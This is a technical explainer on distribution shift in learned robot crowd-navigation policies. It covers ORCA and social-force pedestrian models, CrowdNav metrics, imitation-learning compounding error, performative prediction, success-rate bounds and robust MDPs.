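# Distribution shift in learned robot navigation: human-caused motion absent from training

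## Learned navigation policies and the human motion they are trained on

A learned navigation policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into movement commands. Its parameters are learned from examples rather than set by hand. For a robot that works among people, such as one that carries meals through a hospital or guides visitors around a museum, the examples have to include people in motion. These examples are only a sample of human motion, most often a simulated one, and people in real corridors do things that the sample lacked. Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift.

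The mismatch concerns human-induced motion, meaning any motion that people cause. Mostly this is their own movement, as when a commuter stops suddenly in a station concourse to read a message. People also move objects, as when a diner pushes a chair back into the aisle, and sometimes they move the robot. A passer-by who shoves the robot aside, or a child who spins it round, causes uncommanded motion, which is movement of the robot's body that its policy did not command.

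### What goes into a policy and what comes out

Almost every policy receives a goal position and the robot's own velocity, but policies differ in what they receive about people. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives its policy a list of tracked people, each with a position, a velocity and a body radius. The policy doesn't receive each person's destination or preferred speed, and separate software must first detect and track the people. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) adds five predicted future positions for each person. Later work calls its policy CrowdNav++ and uses it as a baseline.

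Other policies skip the tracking and use sensor data directly. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 13 of these "end-to-end" policies, 11 of which use a two-dimensional lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane. *Visual Navigation Among Humans With Optimal Control as a Supervisor* (Tolani, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses a single colour camera, and its network takes an image, the goal, and the robot's forward and turning speed as input. Images keep information that a list of tracked people omits. *HUMAIN* (Song, Le and colleagues) criticises many planners for reducing people to points or moving circles, which loses body pose and gait that can show somebody is about to turn.

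A learned policy usually outputs a velocity, given as sideways and forward components $(v_x, v_y)$ for a robot that can slide in any direction, or as a speed and a turn rate for one that steers. The policy of Chen and colleagues picks from 80 options (five speeds in sixteen directions), while the policy of Liu and colleagues can choose any velocity up to a cap. Some networks don't output motor commands; the one that Tolani and colleagues trained, for example, outputs a waypoint, which is a position and heading a short way ahead, and a conventional planner drives the robot towards it until the next image arrives.

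### Training by reward and training by imitation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, because the early errors are collisions. The standard description of the problem is a Markov decision process, which Liu and colleagues write as the tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R, \gamma, \mathcal{S}_0 \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, a state $s_t$ being a description of the scene at time step $t$. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the robot. The transition function $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, once the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. $R$ is the reward, a number that scores each step; $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards against earlier ones; $\mathcal{S}_0$ is the set of starting states. The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, gives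 the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

The important thing for what follows is where the people are in this. They sit inside $\mathcal{P}$. Nobody has to write $\mathcal{P}$ down, since the training algorithm only draws samples from it by running the simulator, but whatever rule moves the simulated people fixes how the scene responds to the robot. Replace the rule and $\mathcal{P}$ changes, even though the robot, the goal and the reward stay as they were. (Strictly, the formalism fits a little loosely: a walker's destination affects the next state and yet does not appear in the state that the robot receives. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this with predictions and a network that has a memory.)

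Designers use the reward to specify the behaviour they want. Chen and colleagues give 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a penalty for passing within 0.2 m of a person that grows to −0.1 as the gap closes. Liu and colleagues give 10 for the goal, −20 for a collision and 2 for each metre of progress. They also penalise the robot for entering a spot where they predict a person will be. This penalty is 10 for a prediction one step ahead and halves with each further step. They trained their neural predictor on walks from the same simulator. The pedestrian model, the rule that moves simulated people, therefore affects the policy through the transitions, the predictions in the policy's input, and the reward.

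Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained their network to imitate 3,000 episodes in which the robot followed ORCA, the same collision-avoidance rule that moved the simulated people.

Policies can also be trained by imitation alone. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, engineers collect pairs of observation and expert action and fit the network to reproduce the action, without a reward. The expert may be a person or a planner. Tolani and colleagues used a planner that was given the simulated person's path and every obstacle's location, and trained their network on 125,000 samples to choose the same waypoints from the camera image alone. Song and colleagues train their network to minimise the squared error between its proposed path and a reference path. The training data can also be recordings of people, such as MuSoHu, a dataset described by Alyassi and colleagues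 that contains 100 km of human walking recorded from helmet-mounted sensors. They also note that cloning is weak among moving people because the data are fixed, so a recorded crowd cannot respond to the learner's mistakes.

### ORCA

ORCA stands for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out a version of it that goes as follows. At each step, simulated person $i$ has a preferred velocity $v_i^{d}$, which is full speed straight towards her goal. For each neighbour, the rule computes the velocities that would bring the two of them into contact within a set look-ahead time. It strikes all of these from the velocities that her body can manage, which leaves a feasible set $V_i$. She then takes the feasible velocity nearest to the preferred one:

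$$v_i' = \arg\min_{v \in V_i} \lVert v - v_i^{d} \rVert .$$

ORCA is "reciprocal" because each agent makes half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. If two walkers on a collision course need to change their relative velocity by 0.4 m/s, each changes its own velocity by 0.2 m/s and relies on the other to do the same. This works well when all agents follow the rule. When one of the pair does nothing, only half of the correction is made, and both Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that a robot steered by ORCA often collides when moving among people who ignore it.

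ORCA leaves out much of how people behave. A simulated walker heads for its goal at full speed unless another body is in the way, so it never stops to answer a phone. Nothing keeps walkers together, so families and tour groups do not form. Walkers treat a robot as another disc to avoid, just like a person, so they never come over for a closer look or block its path for fun. ORCA walkers are also rather easy to predict. Liu and colleagues compared a neural trajectory predictor with the assumption that everyone keeps a constant velocity, and the robot's success rate was 89% with the first and 87% with the second. With a more uniform crowd, it was 94% with either. They attribute the similar results to ORCA walkers going straight whenever nobody is near.

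### The social force model

The other common pedestrian model is older and comes from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed in 1995 that pedestrians move as if forces acted on them, where a "force" stands for a motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. The change in a walker's intended velocity $\vec{w}$ is a sum:

$$\frac{d\vec{w}}{dt} = \frac{v^{0}\vec{e} - \vec{v}}{\tau} \;+\; \vec{F}_{\text{people}} \;+\; \vec{F}_{\text{walls}} \;+\; \vec{F}_{\text{attractions}} \;+\; \text{fluctuations}.$$

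The first term pulls the actual velocity $\vec{v}$ towards the desired speed $v^{0}$ in the direction $\vec{e}$ of the goal, over a relaxation time $\tau$. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a $\tau$ of 0.5 s, so a typical walker starts from standstill with an acceleration of about 2.7 m/s². The next two terms push the walker away from other people and from walls, more strongly the closer they are, with half the weight given to effects from outside the walker's field of view. The model also caps speed. This simple model reproduces behaviour seen in real crowds, where people walking in opposite directions form lanes and two groups at a narrow door take turns.

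In principle, the last two terms, attraction and fluctuation, cover much of what ORCA lacks. Helbing and Molnár give friends, street artists and shop windows as examples of attractions, whose pull fades as interest declines, and they attribute the formation of groups to this term. It could also represent a curious onlooker drawn to the robot. The fluctuations represent accidental or deliberate departures from the usual rules. But Helbing and Molnár left both terms out of their own simulations for simplicity, and the version that Van Der Meer and colleagues use to train robots has only the pull of the goal and the push of other people. This reduced model omits the same behaviour as ORCA, because no term sets a walker's desired speed to zero halfway down a corridor or holds companions together. Neither the full model nor the reduced one has a force that deliberately steers a walker into the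 robot's way, which hostility would require.

The two models still produce visibly different crowds. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots both in the same simulator and shows that ORCA walkers turn more sharply and pass closer to one another.

### Goals, fellow learners and recordings

Both rules need a goal for each pedestrian, and simulators mostly choose it at random. Much of the variety in simulated crowds comes from these random goals rather than from the pedestrian model. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians receive a new goal when they reach the old one, and sometimes before. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, they have a 50% chance of receiving a new goal every five steps. The result is a sudden swerve with no cause in the scene, which may be a fair approximation of a person changing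 direction after remembering an errand.

Alyassi and colleagues' table lists an ORCA or social-force crowd for only four of its 13 end-to-end policies. Two of the 13 learned among obstacles that move at constant velocity and don't avoid anyone. Five learned among other robots in training, all running the same policy, which Alyassi and colleagues consider poor preparation for people because the agents all behave alike. Some researchers instead replay recorded human trajectories, which include real stops and groups, but a replayed person follows the recorded path whatever the robot does.

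Pedestrians are called reactive if they respond to the robot and non-reactive if they don't, although non-reactive pedestrians may still avoid each other. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds, calling the robot "visible" when pedestrians reacted to it and "invisible" when they didn't. Liu and colleagues trained with non-reactive pedestrians because a policy can collect high rewards by barging through if everybody makes way. They concede that real people do react, and they describe the behaviour of their simulated humans as "far from realistic".

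### CrowdNav and its measures

CrowdNav, the simulator that Chen and colleagues released, is one of the most widely used in the field and serves as a running example here. In the original version, people start on a circle of 4 m radius and cross to the opposite side. Yao and colleagues use a later, denser version with 20 people and one robot in a 12 by 12 m square, about one person per 7 m², with random starting points and goals. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.2 m and a top speed of 1 m/s, and the people are discs with radii of 0.3 to 0.5 m. ORCA controls the people's motion, and they do not react to the robot. The time step is conventionally 0.25 s, and an episode lasts at most 50 s, or 200 steps.

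Each test episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time, and the success, collision and timeout rates are the shares of episodes that end each way. The intrusion time ratio measures courtesy more than safety. It is the share of time steps at which the robot is where a person will actually be within the next five steps (1.25 s), averaged over episodes.

None of these numbers is enough on its own. Yao and colleagues used the two classic rules to control the robot itself, with the following results.

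| Rule driving the robot | Success | Collision | Timeout | Intrusion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.84% | 27.52% | 4.64% | 1.10% |
| Social force | 15.60% | 21.44% | 62.96% | 3.78% |

The social-force robot collided less often than the ORCA robot, but it usually ran out of time before reaching its goal. The ORCA robot had the lowest intrusion time of the nine methods compared, but also the highest collision rate. Intrusion figures are hard to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured 19.61% for an ORCA robot in their own version of the simulator. Average navigation time can also mislead because it counts only successful episodes, so a policy that crashes in every difficult episode can look fast.

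### What "unmodelled" means

Human-induced motion is unmodelled for a given policy when neither its training data nor its training simulator could produce that motion with more than negligible probability. Motion can be new to the policy without being unmodelled. For example, a CrowdNav pedestrian might walk to a goal that never came up in training, but the simulator could have produced that walk. A jogger's motion at 3 m/s is unmodelled if the simulator caps walkers at 1.5 m/s, as that of Liu and colleagues does.

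Whether a probability is negligible depends on how long training lasts. Yao and colleagues train for 20 million steps, or at least 100,000 episodes, since each episode lasts at most 200 steps. An event that happens by chance in one episode out of a hundred million is possible in the simulator but, for practical purposes, absent from training.

The label also depends on the set-up. Standard CrowdNav does not model pairs of companions. *Crowd navigation in a multi-room environment* (2026), which tests a planner that predicts and optimises rather than a learned policy, simulates crowds in which between 10 and 40% of people come in pairs and some people stand still. However, the experimenters kept standing people away from the robot, the goal and door frames to avoid scenarios with no solution, so the tests exclude the common case of a person who stops in a doorway.

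CrowdNav cannot simulate a shove. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both let the robot reach its commanded velocity instantly, and they compute its next position by adding that velocity times the length of the step to its current position, so a person cannot displace it. Contact with a person also ends the episode, so the policy's training includes no steps after contact.

Objects that people move receive the least coverage of the three. Most published tests concern walking people and tend to treat doors and furniture as fixed. Tolani and colleagues deliberately sampled episodes in which the robot has to get around chairs and through doorways, but they treat everything except the person as static. Alyassi and colleagues' benchmark includes doorways as places where robot and people must coordinate. Yao and colleagues' policy can handle static obstacles only as clusters of motionless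 people, and they say that arbitrary shapes would need additional perception and mapping. Such a policy could represent a hospital trolley that a porter pushes across the robot's path only as one or more extra discs, and in training every moving disc was a person whose motion ORCA controlled.

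## What changes when people move differently

The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ lumps the robot and everybody around it into one probability. Splitting it up shows where a change in human behaviour enters. Let $x_t$ be the robot's position and velocity at step $t$, and $h_t^i$ the position and velocity of person $i$, together with anything she is pushing or carrying. The state $s_t$ contains all of these. If each person picks her next move from the current scene, without knowing what the others are about to do, then

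$$\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=F(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\prod_{i=1}^{N}H_i(h^i_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

$F$ is the robot's dynamics, meaning how its body responds to a command. $H_i$ describes person $i$'s behaviour as the probability of each possible next move, given the whole scene, including the robot. In standard CrowdNav, $H_i$ is ORCA plus the random goal changes, and doesn't depend on the robot.

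An episode also depends on the starting distribution $\mathcal{S}_0$, on the sensors, which turn a state into an observation with probability $O(o_t\mid s_t)$, and on the policy. The probability of a whole episode is the product

$$\mathcal{S}_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} O(o_t\mid s_t)\;\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\;F(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\prod_{i=1}^{N}H_i(h^i_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

(If the policy has memory, $\pi$ depends on all the observations so far instead of only $o_t$.) A distribution shift is a difference in this probability between training and use, so at least one of its five factors must differ.

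| Factor | What can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}_0$ | Where people start and how many there are | Thirty people at lunchtime, after training with twenty |
| $H_i$ | How people move and respond | A commuter who never steps aside |
| $O$ | What the sensors show | An open umbrella that hides two people |
| $\pi$ | Which states the policy brings about | A robot that cuts closer to people than its teacher did |
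| $F$ | How the robot's body responds to a command | A passer-by who holds on to the robot |

A change in $\mathcal{S}_0$ alone is a covariate shift. The robot encounters scenes that were rare or missing in training, but the best response to each scene does not change. If thirty people were in the room, all still following ORCA, a perfectly trained robot would take longer but otherwise perform nearly as well.

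A change in $H_i$ is a transition shift, meaning the world responds differently to the same state and robot action, so the robot's best action can change. Suppose a robot and a woman are about to reach a doorway together. The robot should go if she tends to give way and wait if she doesn't, but she looks the same either way until one of them has to slow down. A robot trained only among people who give way received full reward every time it went, so more of the same training would only reinforce going.

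In practice, a transition shift also causes a covariate shift, since people who respond differently end up in different places. A test that swaps one pedestrian model for another therefore changes both. A change in the sensors usually counts as covariate shift, because the robot should still avoid a half-hidden person. If a low-mounted lidar can't distinguish a pram's wheels from chair legs, though, a reading that used to come from furniture now requires a different action.

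### Shift that the policy causes by itself

The policy can produce a shift without any change in the people. In behavioural cloning, the network trains on states that the expert reached, and in use it meets the states that it reaches itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that the clone departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on the expert's own states, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. A first mistake at step $t$ may put the robot somewhere the expert never went. The training data offer no guidance there, so the clone may go wrong at every one of the remaining $T-t$ steps. Adding this up over all possible times of the first mistake gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, and the theorem has the slightly looser form

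$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $\pi^{*}$ is the expert. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 70 steps, mistakes without after-effects would come to 0.07 per episode, while the bound allows 4.9. At CrowdNav's limit of 200 steps the two figures are 0.2 and 40.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert drives first, and the network trains on that data. Then the network drives, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the network retrains on the old and new data together. As this repeats, the training set gradually includes more of the learner's own mistakes and the expert's corrections. After a number of rounds, the engineers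 keep the version that does best on validation.

In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, a cloned controller did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. The DAgger controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., cloned controllers often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of what to do up close. A robot that imitates a careful expert likewise has no example to follow when it ends up 30 cm from a person.

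DAgger guarantees $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $T$ is the episode length, $\varepsilon_N$ is the best achievable error on the states that the successive learners visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. In the worst case $u$ itself grows with $T$, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning. A robot that drifts a little close to a person in an open hall can recover, but one that drives into a gap that two people are closing may not be able to. *Control Transformer* (Lawson and Qureshi, 2022) uses a related scheme for robots in mazes without people. When the learned policy fails, a planner takes over from the point of failure, and both the failure and the rescue go into the training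 data.

DAgger also does not address $H_i$. It collects the states the learner reaches among whatever people are in the loop. If those are ORCA walkers, the finished policy can recover from its own mistakes among ORCA walkers. Running the loop with real people would address this, but it would expose them to poor early policies.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a clone's error grows only linearly with episode length, rather than quadratically, if the clone trains with the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the same network acts at every step and that network can represent the expert. Without further assumptions, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on this. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, normalised error did not grow with episode length.

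By contrast, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions, such as velocities, the error can grow exponentially with episode length. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves, provided that the clone is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. Their proof uses two systems whose demonstrations are indistinguishable, where copying the expert well enough in one destabilises the other. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem. In their simulations, committing to several actions at a time also avoided it, but this suits crowds badly. At CrowdNav's step of 0.25 s, the blocks of four and eight actions they tried would mean driving for one or two seconds without reacting to anybody.

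The optimistic result also requires a network that can represent the expert, and this condition often isn't met in robot navigation. The planner that taught Tolani and colleagues' network received the person's path as an input, but a camera image doesn't contain that path. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner in this situation will inevitably make some mistakes and needs to interact with the environment to learn well.

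Theory permits anything from no growth to exponential growth, so the question for a robot among people is empirical. Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020) made an early measurement in *Social NCE* (this Liu is not the lead author of the CrowdNav++ work). They cloned an expert, the policy of Chen and colleagues, from 5,000 episodes in CrowdNav with five pedestrians, then recorded the distance from the robot to the nearest person at every frame of 500 test episodes. The clone spent less time than the expert at around 1 m and clearly more below 0.5 m, a range its training data barely covered because the expert was almost never that close. The clone collided in 11.1% of episodes, and in 29% when trained on only 2,000 demonstrations.

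The pedestrians followed the same rule in the demonstrations and the tests, and the starting positions came from the same distribution, so the shift came entirely from the clone's own actions. Liu, Yan and Alahi then added a training term that teaches the network to tell the robot's true next position from made-up bad ones, placed around where other people were about to be. The clone's distances then nearly matched the expert's in the dangerous range, and collisions fell to 3.4%. Placing the bad examples at random instead raised collisions to 18.6%. The experiment doesn't separate collisions caused by unfamiliar states from those caused by plain inaccuracy, and it used only five simulated pedestrians, which is an easy test. But it does show a policy drifting out of its training distribution while the pedestrians follow the same rule as in training.

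### People who react to the robot

$H_i$ depends on the whole state, including the robot. If people respond to the robot by a fixed rule, and the policy trains among people who follow that rule, their reactions cause no shift. Shift occurs when the policy trains with non-reactive pedestrians, as CrowdNav++ did, and then drives among people who react. The robot has learned to do all of the avoiding. A real person will usually do some of it too, which often makes the robot's task easier, but both may also dodge to the same side and have to try again. The robot's presence causes these encounters, which are absent from training.

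The problem goes deeper for anything that learns from recordings of people near a robot. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the general case of a model whose use changes the data it will face. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, the quantity that matters is the performative risk

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

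where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, and ordinary training accounts only for the loss. The natural response is to deploy, collect new data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles down if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Neural-network policies don't have strongly convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them.

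Repeated retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one available. "Performative Prediction" calls a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it brings about. Another model may still have lower performative risk, meaning that it does better on the data it would itself bring about. Suppose a delivery robot always waits, and staff learn to cut in front of it. The recordings then show people who never give way, so a robot retrained on them also waits. It correctly predicts how the people it meets will behave. If the robot had waited less, people might have made room and everybody might have got through sooner, but no recording shows this.

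Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how people would move if the robot acted differently, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth. Suppose a robot predicts that a man will stop, so it drives across his path and makes him stop. The prediction is correct, but it provides no evidence about where he would have walked if the robot had stayed out of his way.

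Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SACSoN*, turn that missing comparison into something a robot can train on. They ask how differently a person would have moved had the robot simply stood still. A neural network predicts the person's next positions from the past paths of person and robot and from the robot's planned path. It runs once with the real plan, which gives $\hat h_{t+i}$, and once with a plan of staying put, which gives $\hat h^{\text{still}}_{t+i}$. The training penalty is the average squared gap over the next eight steps:

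$$J_{\text{cp}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big\lVert \hat h^{\text{still}}_{t+i}-\hat h_{t+i}\big\rVert^{2}.$$

A second penalty keeps the robot out of people's personal space. To collect training data for the predictor, robots drove around university buildings for 75 hours over 24 days and recorded more than 4,000 encounters. For half of the data, the robot deliberately approached people. The predictor's mean squared error was 0.0147 when trained only on simulated social-force walkers and 0.0084 when trained on the encounters where the robot approached people, a rare direct measurement of the gap between simulated and real $H_i$.

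In 15 runs with a real robot, the full method always reached its goal and hit a pedestrian once. A version with neither penalty reached the goal in 80% of runs and hit pedestrians 20 times. The difference is large, but it comes from few runs, and the experimenters had asked the pedestrians to walk around near the robot. It also can't be attributed to the disturbance measure alone, because the comparison also removed the personal-space penalty.

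If the penalty works as intended, it should also limit the performative shift, since recordings made in advance can more easily cover people who walk as they would past a parked robot. But the measure includes only the nearest moving person. Its baseline is also a stationary robot rather than no robot, so it misses any disturbance that a parked robot would cause too.

### A bound on the change in success

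There is a general limit on how much the success rate can change when people behave only slightly differently. Stating it requires a measure of "slightly", and here that is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. For discrete distributions $p$ and $q$ it equals $\tfrac12\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$. Suppose that in every situation the training crowd could produce, the distribution of all the people's joint next move is within total variation distance $e$ of the one in training, and that nothing else changes.

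Now run the training crowd and the new crowd side by side from the same start, with the same random numbers for the robot. At each step, draw the two crowds' moves together in such a way that they coincide as often as possible. A standard result on coupling, as this technique is known, guarantees that they can coincide with probability at least $1-e$. As long as they have coincided so far, the two scenes are identical, the robot sees the same thing and does the same thing, and the next step starts level. The chance of getting through $T$ steps without a difference is therefore at least $(1-e)^T$. Episodes without a difference end the same way, so the success rates $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ can differ only through the rest:

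$$\lvert S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{train}}\rvert\;\le\;1-(1-e)^{T}.$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same argument to compare two versions of a robot's policy in a fixed world, whereas here the policy stays fixed and the way people move changes.

For example, $e=0.01$ if a crowd follows the training rule except for a 1% chance at each step that somebody does something else. Over $T=70$ steps, which is 17.5 s of CrowdNav time, $1-0.99^{70}\approx0.505$, so the success rate could change by about 50 percentage points. Over a full 200 steps, it could change by 87 points. To guarantee a change of no more than 5 points over 70 steps, $e$ would have to be below about 0.0007.

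The bound also gets looser as more people are present, because $e$ has to cover all of them at once. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) combines the differences $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for two sets of agents as $\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. If 20 people each depart from the rule independently 1% of the time, $e$ is 18% per step, and over 70 steps the bound is nearly 100 points.

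These numbers bound the change in success rate but do not predict its size or direction. The 1% could be people stepping out of the robot's way, which would raise the success rate. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in training could succeed anywhere between about 40% and 100% of the time when people move differently. The bound also ignores the consequences of each departure. It treats the first one as deciding the episode, although most departures happen on the far side of the room or end quickly. The worst case is possible, but it would take someone whose every departure from the rule is as harmful as stepping in front of the robot at the last instant.

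Total variation also exaggerates small differences in motion. Once a walker's goal is fixed, ORCA prescribes one exact velocity. Someone who always walks 1 cm/s faster never matches that velocity, so $e=1$ and the bound allows any change, although the robot would hardly do worse. Simchowitz and colleagues raise the same problem for imitation, where a learner can't match a deterministic expert in total variation when actions are continuous. The bound does establish that small differences per step can add up to a large difference per episode. How much they add up has to be measured, and the losses of success found in tests are very uneven.

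### Runners, couples, onlookers and children

The definitions are harder to apply to particular people. Someone who runs through the room at 3 m/s seems to cause a covariate shift, since the policy receives a velocity it never met in training and the right response is still to keep clear. But if she is walking and then breaks into a run, the same observed state leads to a different next state than it did in training, which is a transition shift. The distinction also affects the bound. If she is running from the start, the change belongs to $\mathcal{S}_0$ and counts once per episode instead of once per step. If such runners appear in 5% of episodes and everything else matches training, the success rate can change by at most 5 percentage points.

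A couple walking arm in arm is a harder case, because each person's motion may be ordinary on its own. Suppose that each pedestrian who meets the robot goes left or right with equal probability. Two strangers who choose independently end up on the same side half the time, while the couple always do. Each pedestrian's individual distribution is the same in both cases, but the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.5. The product formula at the start of this section fails for the couple because it assumes that people choose independently. A robot that expects the two to part and let it through will wait for a gap that won't open.

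A man may also stop to film the robot. Training may well have included a person standing still two metres away, such as someone who had just reached his goal, so a single observation of the man can be entirely in-distribution. His later behaviour differs from training because he stays, and perhaps turns or steps sideways to keep the robot in shot. This is a transition shift, and the robot causes it. If the robot waits for him to move on while he waits for it to act, neither moves. The disturbance measure of Hirose and colleagues could be near zero here, since he would film a parked robot too.

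Children who block the robot on purpose fit the model worst. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) reports that children in a shopping mall persistently obstructed a robot, and that some of them kicked or punched it. Kicks affect $F$ as well as $H_i$. A child who wants to be in the way picks the move that is worst for the robot, so the direction of the change is predictable in this case, and the large losses that the bound permits become much more plausible. Such a child also probably doesn't have a fixed $H_i$. If the robot learns to go round on the left, the child will stand on the left, which makes the child's behaviour a function of the policy.

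Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when children abuse the robot, which required observing the children first. They combined the model with a pedestrian simulator so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it began. This reduced the abuse in the real mall.

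## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

Researchers might call the mall robot's success "generalisation" or "robustness", but they use both words for several different results. A policy may succeed in new scenes of the kind it trained on, or among people who move by different rules from those in training. Its performance may drop only slightly under any change within a stated range. Or it may do badly at first and then improve. Evidence for one of these results is weak evidence for the others, so each needs its own formula.

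### New scenes and new distributions

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a notation for this. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in the test conditions. The survey's contextual Markov decision process is a family of decision processes, one for each value of a context $c$. The context determines the starting states, the transitions, the sensor readings and the reward, and it stays the same throughout an episode. In a video game, the context could be the random seed that generates a level. In crowd navigation, it could be the number of people, the pedestrian model and the model's settings. If a pedestrian strolls for ten seconds and then runs, a single context covers both and specifies the change of pace.

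Let $S(\pi,c)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. (Kirk and colleagues use expected total reward, but the formulas have the same shape.) Suppose the designers draw $n$ training contexts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ from a distribution $p$. Generalisation to new samples from the same distribution means that this gap is small:

$$G_{\text{same}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(\pi,c_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\,S(\pi,c).$$

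A policy that has memorised its training scenes has a large gap between training and test performance. In Procgen, a suite of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as an example, a policy trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels that the generator can produce. Standard CrowdNav tests are milder because training and test scenes come from the same generator and training is not limited to a fixed number of scenes. Kirk and colleagues say that this kind of test shows little more than that the policy hasn't memorised its training scenes. A policy could pass it on 500 unseen scenes and still fail among people who don't follow ORCA.

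For generalisation to a different distribution, the test contexts come from some $q$ that differs from $p$:

$$G_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\,S(\pi,c)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\,S(\pi,c).$$

A bad policy can have a small gap. A robot that drives at random has a gap of about zero because it fails everywhere, and the gap can be negative if the new people happen to be easier to get past. The gap also can't be calculated until someone specifies $q$. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation across all settings, since a change that helps in some may do harm in others. For example, a robot that expects people to give way will do better in a courteous crowd but worse among hurried commuters.

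### Robustness over a set

An average can hide a disaster. If a robot always succeeds in 95% of contexts and always hits somebody in the remaining 5%, its average success is 95%. Robustness concerns the worst case. A policy is robust over a set $U$ of contexts, with margin $\delta$, if

$$\min_{c\in U}S(\pi,c)\;\ge\;S_{\text{train}}(\pi)-\delta .$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, built this idea into the decision process itself. He replaced the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones and looked for the policy with the best worst case:

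$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

He describes it as a contest in which the designer picks a policy, then an adversary who has seen it picks the worst transition function in the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, study the same contest with costs in place of rewards. They distinguish an adversary who chooses once for the whole episode from one who can choose again at every step. The robot can do no better against the step-by-step adversary, but that version is much easier to calculate, so they solve it. Their policies are guaranteed to tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities "within given sets".

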